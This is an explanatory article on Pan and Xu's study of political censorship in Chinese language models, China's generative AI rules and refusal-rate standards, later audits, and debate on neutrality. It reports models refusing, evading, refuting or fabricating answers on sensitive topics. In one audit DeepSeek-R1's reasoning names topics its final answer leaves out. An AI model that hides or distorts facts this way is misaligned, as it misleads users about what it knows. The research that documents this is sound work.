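# Jennifer Pan on censorship in Chinese language models, China's AI rules and the politics of value alignment

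## Jennifer Pan and China's rules for generative AI

Jennifer Pan is a political scientist at Stanford University who studies digital media and authoritarian politics, mainly in China. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Pan, Gary King and Margaret Roberts found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism of the government but suppressed posts that could bring people together to act. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the three ran randomized experiments and took part in the censorship system themselves. Her later work covers propaganda, welfare policy and, more recently, AI. She co-wrote a 2025 position paper which argues that political neutrality in AI is impossible. She then worked with Xu Xu, a political scientist at Princeton, on *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*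 (2026), which compares how nine models answer questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu begin their explanation of the differences with Chinese law.

### How a model comes to answer as it does

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text in reply to a prompt. Its developer first trains it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In this stage, called pre-training, the model also learns facts and habits of phrasing. If the training text hardly mentions an event, the model will learn little about it.

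In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer collects examples or ratings of good answers and adjusts the model towards them. A model learns what to decline mostly at this stage. Both stages change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An application filter is separate software that checks questions before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks some of them without changing the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the effects of both training stages but not the filter.

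Alignment means shaping a model to behave according to chosen aims and values, whoever chooses them. In this sense, training a model to decline requests for bomb recipes and training it to decline questions about Tiananmen are both alignment.

### The Interim Measures, article by article

China's main rule on generative AI is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued it with six other bodies that July, and it took effect on 15 August. Its official aims, set out in Article 1, are to promote the healthy development and regulated use of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and calls for "tolerant and cautious" management.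 Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, domestic work on algorithms and chips, and the opening of public data.

The talk of innovation had some effect on the rules. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, covered more than services for the public and gave providers three months to retrain a model after finding unlawful output. The drafters dropped both provisions after a public consultation.

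Under Article 2 of the final Measures, the rules apply to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

The political requirements are in Article 4, which says providers and users must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The same clause bans content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The article's other clauses, on discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and transparency, would be familiar to a European regulator.

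The Measures do not spell out the core socialist values. The Communist Party's official list has twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship for the individual. It is hard to see how a developer could use this list, which includes democracy and freedom, to decide whether a model may describe the protests of 1989. The bans are easier to apply, although "harming the nation's image" could cover almost any unflattering fact.

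Several articles regulate how models are built. Under Article 7, providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources and improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label that data. Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content, so a company is liable for its model's output much as if it had published the output itself. When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the material, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

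Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The capacity for social mobilization is close to what King, Pan and Roberts found censors cared about a decade earlier. Article 4 is much broader, at least on paper.

Article 21 leaves most penalties to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings and public criticism, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Violations that amount to crimes can be prosecuted.

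### From a value to a pass mark

To find out whether its model upholds the core socialist values, a company has to consult a technical standard. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The current version, in force since 1 November 2025, is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

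An appendix lists 31 risks. The first eight are classed as content that violates the core socialist values, and they repeat the bans in Article 4 almost word for word. None of the twelve values is among them, so under the test, a model upholds the values if it avoids these eight kinds of content. Nine more risks concern discrimination, and the rest concern commercial violations, personal rights and services with special safety needs.

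The company must then build a library of keywords for spotting risky text, a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing what the model generates, and two banks for testing refusals. One of these holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the first 17 risks. The other holds at least 500 that it should answer, and must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, image, history, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs". A tester draws at least 300 questions from each of these two banks. If the tester draws exactly 300 from each, the model passes if it refuses at least 285 from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second.

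| Item | Threshold | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or "unhealthy" material in a data source | At most 5%, or the company may not use the source | Main text |
| Training data free of such material, by manual check | At least 96% of 4,000 or more samples | Reference appendix |
| Training data free of such material, by automated check | At least 98% of a sample of 10% or more | Reference appendix |
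| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates | Reference appendix |
| Model output free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | Main text |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | Reference appendix |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | Reference appendix |

The maximum refusal rate deserves as much attention as the minimum, because a model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail. It has to answer some questions about the political system, and because the output test applies too, those answers must avoid all 31 risks. This presumably pushes companies to train models to give acceptable answers as well as to refuse, which a researcher who counted only refusals would miss.

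The standard also covers every stage at which a company can control content. Its fourth chapter requires companies to filter all training data. The fifth suggests fine-tuning on specially labelled safety data. It also defines the output under test as what the model produces before any other processing, so a company cannot use a later filter to bring a failing model up to the 90% mark. The sixth requires providers to screen what users type and suspend service to those who keep entering illegal or unhealthy content.

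The 2025 standard is labelled GB/T, which means it is recommended. The refusal rates were requirements in TC260's 2024 version, but in 2025 they moved to an appendix headed "for Reference". The main text still requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The 2025 standard is also described in its text as support for filing and registration, so a company that needs to file has a strong practical reason to meet the rates. The Georgetown research centre CSET, which translated both versions, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry.

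### Filings, audits and campaigns

The CAC publishes running counts of filings. Pan and Xu cite 238 services for 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 for 2025 and a total of 748 by the end of that year. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered with a local office, a lighter procedure open to products that call an already filed model. The counts cover only services that got through, so they don't show how many applicants the regulator turned back or what it made the others change.

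Pan and Xu rely on two accounts of what happens inside the process. One is a 2025 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. According to the passage they quote, specialised CAC teams audited Chinese models with a strong focus on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries. This closely matches the standard's approach, which also uses a rate and a notion of what is appropriate.

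The other is the CAC's own reporting on "Clear and Bright: Rectifying the Abuse of AI Technology", a campaign from April to July 2025. According to the regulator, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages, while 360 and DeepInsight improved their systems for recognising and blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Pan and Xu present this as evidence that the CAC required companies to modify their models. The quoted passage describes changes to data collection and filtering, which is slightly different. It is also the regulator's account of its own success and includes no figures for political content.

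A second campaign followed in 2026. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* for July 2026 reports that the campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. Those totals do not separate political content from fraud or pornography, so they show that the regulator is active but reveal little about political censorship.

The Interim Measures were still the legal basis for filing in November 2026, but related laws and rules have changed. Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* for January 2026 reports that an amended Cybersecurity Law, one of the statutes behind Article 21, had come into force. Separate interim rules for AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July. The same month, the CAC reopened consultation on its general rules for internet services, with comments due by 2 August. Article 3 of the draft, in the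 CAC's *Notice on the Draft Revision of the Measures for Internet Information Services* (2026), would make Party leadership and the core socialist values the guide for every such service. A general AI law is further off, though China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reports that the government intends to speed up legislation.

### Delegated enforcement

Pan and Xu read the Measures as an extension of an older arrangement. On Chinese social media, the state sets the limits, companies monitor and delete what their users post, and the CAC oversees the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Political scientists call this delegated enforcement. Pan and Xu also base their definition of censorship on it. They define censorship as content restrictions that the government mandates and that companies carry out under regulatory compulsion. This definition excludes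 a company that avoids politics only because its customers are bored by the subject.

The legal texts support the reading well. Article 14 leaves detection and correction to the provider, Article 19 requires the provider to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors, and TC260's 2024 document let companies assess themselves if the legal representative and the responsible managers signed the report. Pan and Xu could have put more emphasis on one difference from social media. Platforms delete what users have already written, while an AI company has to control text that its model has not yet generated, in answer to questions the company cannot foresee. The obvious way to do that is to change the model.

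The law is evidence of what companies must do, but it does not prove that the rules cause any particular answer. Pan and Xu say only that the regulations "have the potential to influence" what Chinese models produce. They acknowledge that the Measures are also meant to promote innovation and protect privacy and public safety, as AI rules elsewhere are.

### Which models have to file

Pan and Xu overstate the rules when they write that the Measures "require government approval of all China-originating LLMs before release", though a few lines later they give the narrower rule of Article 17. The Interim Measures regulate only services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the origin of the underlying model. Of these, only services that can sway opinion or mobilise people must be assessed and filed. Article 17 also requires filing rather than approval, and leaves the timing to other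 provisions. A filing that the regulator can refuse may work much like an approval in practice, but that claim needs its own evidence.

The distinction matters a great deal for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, though it hardly matters for Baidu, whose Ernie Bot serves the Chinese public. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide services, including through programmable interfaces. Someone who downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot in Shanghai plainly fits that definition, but a laboratory that only uploads the weights does not obviously fit it. If the users are all abroad, Article 2 seems to exclude the laboratory entirely. However, the Measures do not expressly exempt open weights, and a regulator could argue that a download page open to mainland users is itself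 a service to the public.

Even laboratories that don't have to file their models have had commercial reasons to comply. Under TC260's 2024 document, a company that built its service on someone else's foundation model had to choose a filed one, so an unfiled model was of little use to Chinese business customers. The main requirements of the 2025 standard omit that clause, but the lighter registration route is still open only to products that call a filed model.

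A laboratory may also publish the same weights that run its chatbot in China. The upload may not require a filing, but the model has already been trained to pass the standard's tests on raw output, and any effects of that training on its answers remain in the downloaded version.

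## What Pan and Xu's comparison of nine models shows

If companies follow Article 4 and the tests behind it, Chinese models should avoid some political subjects that other models discuss. Pan and Xu checked this by putting the same 145 questions to four models from China and five from the United States, which they call China models and non-China models.

### The questions and the measures

Every question begins "Please tell me about" and names a person, event, law or organisation. The full list in Pan and Xu's supporting information has 74 questions drawn from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, 57 from Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and 14 from events that censors had suppressed on social media. Pan and Xu wrote the list in June 2023 and tested the models in 2025, so the questions were already two years old.

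Pan and Xu class 30 of the questions as less sensitive, because the government allows public discussion of the subject or promotes its own account of it. These include questions about Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They picked the 30 by judgment and then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on each.

The China models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot, tested in 2023, and DeepSeek, tested in 2025. The non-China models were Llama2, Llama2-uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested in 2023, and GPT-4o, tested in 2025. Pan and Xu put the questions to all nine models in simplified Chinese, and to all but Ernie Bot in English too. They ran through the list in 100 separate conversations with each model, in a new random order each time, but could not complete all 100 for Ernie Bot. Varying the temperature, a setting that controls how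 random the output is, made little difference.

Pan and Xu measured refusals, length and inaccuracy. An answer counts as a refusal if it is short (under 100 characters) and contains a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This rule agrees with human and machine judgments more than 90% of the time. Length is the number of characters the user sees. An answer is "completely inaccurate" if it leaves out the key components of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu has to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. This measure is rougher and agrees with human judges 83% of the time.

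### Refusals, errors and short answers

The table gives the results for Chinese prompts at the lowest temperature Pan and Xu used for each model. The lengths exclude refusals.

| Model | Refusals | Completely inaccurate | Characters, all questions | Characters, 30 less-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 8.3% | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 22.6% | 425 | 602 |
| Ernie Bot | 31.7% | 17.7% | 246 | 321 |
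| ChatGLM | 9.9% | 8.6% | 447 | 457 |
| Llama2-uncensored | 2.8% | not measured | 328 | 331 |
| GPT-4 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 382 | 413 |
| Llama2 | 1.3% | not measured | 318 | 322 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6.2% | 513 | 550 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8.0% | 965 | 1,102 |

The refusal gap is large and hard to attribute to a flaw in the measure. Even ChatGLM, the China model that refuses least often, refuses more than three times as often as any non-China model. Differences of a point or two among the American models probably mean very little, since the one called "uncensored" has the highest rate of the five.

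The evidence for an accuracy gap is much weaker. Pan and Xu write that China models are significantly more inaccurate than GPT-3.5, but their regression supports this only for Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. BaiChuan and ChatGLM have inaccuracy rates about two points higher than GPT-3.5's, with a standard error of 3.4 points. Both rates are lower than that of GPT-4, which gets 10% to 11% completely wrong, depending on temperature.

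BaiChuan's score may also make it look more accurate than it is. It refuses 60% of questions and is completely inaccurate on only 8%, so its refusals cannot have been counted as inaccurate, and the regression uses all 145 questions for every model. If the refusals stay in the denominator, as they seem to, BaiChuan's error rate among the questions it answers is about 21%. The same calculation gives 36% for DeepSeek, 26% for Ernie Bot and around 10% for both ChatGLM and GPT-4. On that reading, three of the four China models have an accuracy problem, and ChatGLM is the exception.

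Pan and Xu sort the completely inaccurate answers into three patterns. The first is refutation, in which the model disputes the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was a democracy activist. The second is avoidance, in which the model leaves out the central fact. One model answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, and said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". The third is fabrication. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

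The Liu example could be censorship, but it could also be a hallucination by a model trained on very little text about him. Pan and Xu acknowledge that thin training data can produce such errors. Still, Liu's absence is not unique to their study. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, from Reporters Without Borders, describes tests of three Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and Ernie, none of which gave information about him.

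Pan and Xu report that China models write less on average than non-China models, even excluding refusals. GPT-4o accounts for most of the difference. With each model weighted equally, the China models average 364 characters and the non-China models 501. Without GPT-4o, the non-China average drops to 385. DeepSeek and ChatGLM both write more than GPT-4, and BaiChuan writes slightly more than either version of Llama2.

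A better test is to compare the length of each model's answers on the full list with their length on the less-sensitive questions. DeepSeek's answers are 29% shorter on the full list, Ernie Bot's 23% and BaiChuan's 20%. The largest drop for a non-China model is 12%, for GPT-4o, though ChatGLM, a Chinese model, drops only 2%. Pan and Xu don't make this comparison, but it supports their case better than the raw lengths do because it accounts for some models being wordier than others.

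### From origin to regulation

These results show that the China models behave differently, but not that regulation is the reason. Under Pan and Xu's definition, the behaviour is censorship only if regulation causes it. They consider three other explanations: different training data, different commercial aims, and weaker technology. They test these in two ways and then look at timing.

If Chinese training data were responsible, a model should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. All the models do, but the gap between languages within each model is much smaller than the gap between China and non-China models. Pan and Xu claim only that differences in model development "cannot, by themselves, account for the full differences", which is weaker than saying that deliberate intervention matters more than training data.

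I think even the weaker claim needs a little care.

A model has one set of weights, so whatever it learned from Chinese text can affect its English answers too. The English and Chinese versions of a question are also not always equivalent. One question asks about the "Great Chinese Famine" in English but uses the official phrase, "three years of difficulty", in Chinese. Another asks about the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English and the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese. Blunter English wording could raise the refusal rate in English and make the language gap look smaller than it is. At least one pair could have the opposite effect, because it uses "Republic of China" in Chinese and "Taiwan" in English.

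Training data can also slant models that no Chinese regulator oversees. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to research described by Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

The gap shrinks considerably on the 30 less-sensitive questions. It should have persisted if China models were just less capable, or their makers more cautious in general. This is good evidence against weak technology as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against training data as the cause, because Pan and Xu kept only subjects they could find on Baidu, and a Chinese developer can easily collect text on those subjects. A model trained on little text about a banned protest might well answer "I do not know", which counts as a refusal under the keyword rule.

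BaiChuan most often refuses questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and then protest and association. It rarely refuses questions about Chinese leaders and policies or about historical events, and the other China models show much the same order. If a company avoided politics because its customers found it dull, it would have no reason to discuss Xi Jinping but refuse to discuss Tiananmen. The order fits what the state censors, although decades of censorship have also shaped the training data in the same direction.

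The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refuses far less often than the three China models released later. Non-China models released before and after that date differ little in how often they refuse.

One model is weak evidence, however. BaiChuan and Ernie Bot both came out under the Measures, yet their refusal rates differ by 28 points, more than the 22 points between Ernie Bot and ChatGLM. So a gap of this size can arise between two Chinese companies under the same rules. Pan and Xu suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its openness. And its developers already had rules to consider, since the CAC had published its draft of the Measures in April and China already regulated synthetic content. A convincing test would follow successive models from several developers before and after the Measures, and compare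 them with foreign models over the same months.

Pan and Xu call the ChatGLM pattern "suggestive" and say that their observational, cross-sectional study does not establish a causal link. Pan made a stronger claim in a 2026 interview with Truex, a fellow China scholar, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, describing "a very clear change after the policy came out". The published data do not support a claim that strong, because the paper has before-and-after evidence only for ChatGLM. She described the law more accurately than the paper does, telling Truex that the regulation covers models used in China's domestic market.

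### Where services block content

Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, the interfaces that let software query a model directly, and studied individual answers. In manual tests, they also found censorship of whole conversations and of accounts. Ernie Bot, for instance, sometimes suggested changing the topic and then erased the conversation.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked at this outer layer in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they asked five consumer services 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated the test five times. They decrypted the traffic between their browser and each server to see at what point a service stopped an answer.

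| Service | Questions blocked at least once, English | Questions blocked at least once, simplified Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% |

All five services blocked some questions on arrival and some answers during or after generation. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also imposed blocks after a web search returned results. Questions were blocked very consistently across runs, but answers were not, presumably because the model words its answer differently each time. Of the 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had their answers blocked in all five runs.

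In these late blocks, the model has often produced the content that the service then hides. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, and the page replaced it with an error message. Xi is one of Pan and Xu's less-sensitive subjects, so a filter can be stricter than the model behind it.

DeepSeek's 38% here and the 36% that Pan and Xu found measure different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm Pan and Xu's result. Ablove and colleagues counted blocks by the service and left out refusals that come from the model's own training, while Pan and Xu counted apologies from either source. A keyword rule can't always distinguish a block from a model's refusal. For example, Doubao's filter displays "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which contains two of the phrases on Pan and Xu's list. An API can also have a filter, so Pan and Xu's refusal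 rates don't show how much of the refusal behaviour comes from the model's weights.

### Audits of newer models

Seven of the nine models date from 2023. For 2025, Pan and Xu compare only DeepSeek and GPT-4o. They ask other researchers to update and expand the questions. Several later audits cover newer models, but none repeats the original design.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it in Chinese, through DeepSeek's API, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. Twelve topics, or 1.9%, produced an error or an empty reply. On another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the final answer contained none. None of 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics produced either result.

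These rates are well below Pan and Xu's 36% for DeepSeek, but the archive includes many milder subjects, such as the economy and education, and the definitions differ. A count of outright refusals would have missed most of the suppression, which is the more useful finding. Qiu and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that the model's answers leave out information it has. They may be right, but a model can repeat a question's words in its reasoning without having any information about the subject.

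*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models in February 2026 with ten questions about Taiwan in each of two languages, English and Chinese. All six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages, while GPT-5.2 scored full marks in both. Ko is a Taiwanese legislator, and an answer passes only if it acknowledges Taiwan's sovereignty, so the benchmark measures agreement with a position as well as openness. The scores do not divide neatly by country of origin, since the French Mistral Large 3 scored below China's MiniMax M2.

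Ko puts the most emphasis on the finding that DeepSeek Chat scored lower in English (one out of ten) than in Chinese (five), and suggests that this reflects deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. The difference comes from four questions. Ko reports it as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the exact version of the same test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives p = 0.125.

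CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a think tank in Bratislava, found a language gap in the opposite direction. In April 2026 its author asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. Claude then scored how far each answer drifted from the country in question towards official Chinese positions. On the ten most sensitive topics, with Taiwan left out, the share of answers with substantial drift was:

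| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Language matters far more here for three of the four models than it did in Pan and Xu's study. One plausible reason is that CEIAS measured what the answers contained, while Pan and Xu compared languages only on refusals. A model may refuse at similar rates in both languages and still repeat official phrases much more often in Chinese.

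The CEIAS test also has weaknesses. It ran each question once per language and included no non-Chinese models, so it cannot show how much drift is normal. It also used OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes questions to various hosting companies, some of which may add instructions or run modified versions of the models.

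## Whether alignment carries a state's political values

Pan and Xu present their result as evidence of political bias from government censorship. They do not frame it as a finding about alignment. The wider claim, that aligning a model can build a state's politics into it, is an inference from their work, and it needs more than their data supply:

1. Training a model to fit chosen values is alignment, whoever chooses them.
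2. Chinese rules require companies that serve the public to make their models' output fit values chosen by the state.
3. Companies comply at least partly through post-training, and that training changes how their models answer political questions.
4. So the alignment of these models carries the state's political values.

The first premise is a definition, and the text of Article 4 and the national standard supports the second. The third is harder to establish, because Pan and Xu's refusal rates do not isolate the effect of post-training.

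### Inherited bias and required bias

Pan and Xu write that most research on bias in language models concerns bias that models inherit from society. A model picks up stereotypes from its training text and from the people who rate its answers, without anyone ordering it. Censorship, as Pan and Xu define it, starts with a government's demand.

Pan and Xu also describe a route that falls between the two. The Chinese state influences what people and newspapers write, and decades of deletion have left little about protests on the Chinese web. A model trained on that text absorbs some of the state's preferences, even if its developer is outside China and received no instruction. Suppose one model gives little information about Tiananmen because its training data contained little, and another because its developer trained it to pass a refusal test. Only the second fits Pan and Xu's definition of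 censorship, but a user might not be able to tell them apart.

### Why there is no neutral model to compare with

Pan and eleven co-authors argue that no system can fully achieve political neutrality in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. On this view, calling a model biased does not imply that an unbiased one is possible.

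Part of their case is philosophical. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

The technical part is weaker. Training data and human raters are biased, and a model that is balanced on average can still give slanted answers. These problems make neutrality very difficult, but Fisher and colleagues themselves call the complete removal of bias an "unsolved research challenge", which is a weaker claim than impossibility. They also concede that one narrow kind of neutrality may be achievable, in which political principles are justified without claiming that one way of life is superior.

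They still think developers should try to get closer to neutrality, which they treat as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. They argue that greater neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, allows for doubt about which view is right, and makes manipulation less likely. But they note that users often prefer models that agree with them, that enforced balance can itself look like censorship, and that presenting every side may mean repeating poor information.

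The paper describes eight ways to approximate neutrality, at the level of a single answer, a whole system, or all the systems in use. In the definitions below, M(x) is the output of model M for input x.

| Level | Technique | Definition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | M(x) = ∅; the answer has no content | Withholds information |
| Output | Avoidance | dist(M(x), y*) > k; the answer is related to the question but stays a set distance from a direct reply, y* | Can confuse, or hint at a view |
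| Output | Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ}; the answer gives all m reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output | Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)}; a biased answer comes with a description of its bias | The answer may still sway the user |
| System | Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L); answers stay similar across users or political topics K and L | Leaves no room for personal needs |
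| System | Reflective neutrality | A user with bias j gets a model with bias j | Reinforces existing views |
| System | System transparency | A model with bias i comes with a description, B(i) | Discloses bias without removing it |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k; the available models differ enough from one another | Users must know each model's bias |

Suppose a model refuses every question about Tiananmen but readily answers questions about Xi Jinping. Because it gives no output on Tiananmen, it meets the definition of refusal, a technique the paper rates as fair. But it fails uniform neutrality, because it writes several paragraphs on one topic and nothing on the other. Fisher and colleagues warn that one-sided refusal can bias a system even if each refusal looks neutral.

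However, the example assumes that the two topics are comparable, which the formula doesn't establish. The paper itself compares two presidents, Trump and Obama, whereas a massacre and a head of state arguably call for different handling. Comparing Xi with the dissident Liu Xiaobo, or Tiananmen with a massacre in another country, would make unequal treatment harder to justify.

Under the ecosystem definition, a model that follows the Chinese state's line could count towards neutrality, provided users know it follows that line, because it increases the variety of models available worldwide. It adds much less variety inside China, where the other public services have to meet the same content rules.

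### A label, and a small test

Fisher and colleagues propose giving users a "political nutrition label" that would show where a model leans on several scales, such as economic and social ideology or attitudes to the establishment. The label would also describe the training data and the people who built and tested the model, and it would have separate versions for different countries and languages.

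It is unclear who should write the label. A government could make it compulsory, as the United States does for food, but Fisher and colleagues warn that a ruling party could then reward models for supporting its leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have little money and no power to make companies comply. China's standard already raises some of Fisher and colleagues' concerns, because a public authority chose which political questions matter and companies have to pass the test rather than publish the result.

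The paper also includes a trial of the output-level techniques, built around American politics. The researchers chose a desired response for each type of question and then looked at what the models did. On political opinion questions, where they wanted the model to lay out the reasonable views, the results were:

| Model | Several views | Took a side without saying so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 0.7% |
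| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 91.9% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 20.8% |

These models are now several generations old, and the trial was rough even for its time. GPT-4o did the labelling but was also one of the models tested, and it came out best. Two people checked 15 answers per dataset and reached 75% agreement. The percentages for opinion questions correspond to 149 answers per model, although the method describes 3,000 prompts.

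R1 also looks more reckless in the text than in the appendix. The text reports an 83% "non-refusal rate" on 30 harmful questions, but the appendix labels show that R1 avoided two-thirds of the questions without formally refusing. None of this is much evidence about Chinese state values, since the questions barely touch Chinese politics.

### State influence through training data

The best evidence that states can influence language models without an alignment step is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature*. Margaret Roberts, who worked with Pan on the neutrality paper and the earlier censorship research, is a co-author.

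The researchers began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking official domains would miss most of the material.

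Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked indirectly for state media in it. They gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further pre-trained separate copies of Llama 2 13b, an American open-weight model, on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary Chinese web text. Each copy then went through the same standard post-training in English. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no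 and described China as a democratic country.

An observer who saw only that copy's answers might have thought someone had aligned it with Beijing, but nobody had. Inferring alignment from output alone can therefore mislead. The change may not be as large in commercial models. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have had an unusually large effect on its answers.

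Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which came from the Chinese prompt, and judged that answer friendlier to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. A language model judged answers to questions from real users, with similar results.

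The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Other differences between languages could contribute to this correlation. Messing, a co-author, repeated the comparison across 38 countries with current models and found that the pattern held, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

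In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) tried to avoid the problem of translation. They gave seven Western models the same prompts in both simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The prompts covered censored keywords, political prisoners and other sensitive subjects, with 491 random nouns as a control.

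They report evidence of "censorship bias" in every model, but the results vary by measure. They counted a significant difference in refusals as evidence whichever script had more, and most models refused more often in traditional characters. A more direct measure used a classifier trained to tell the censored encyclopedia Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. By that measure, four of the seven models gave answers more like censored text when prompted in simplified characters. One of the four, Llama 3.2, also showed a significant difference on the random nouns, so GPT-4o and two Gemini models are the clearest cases.

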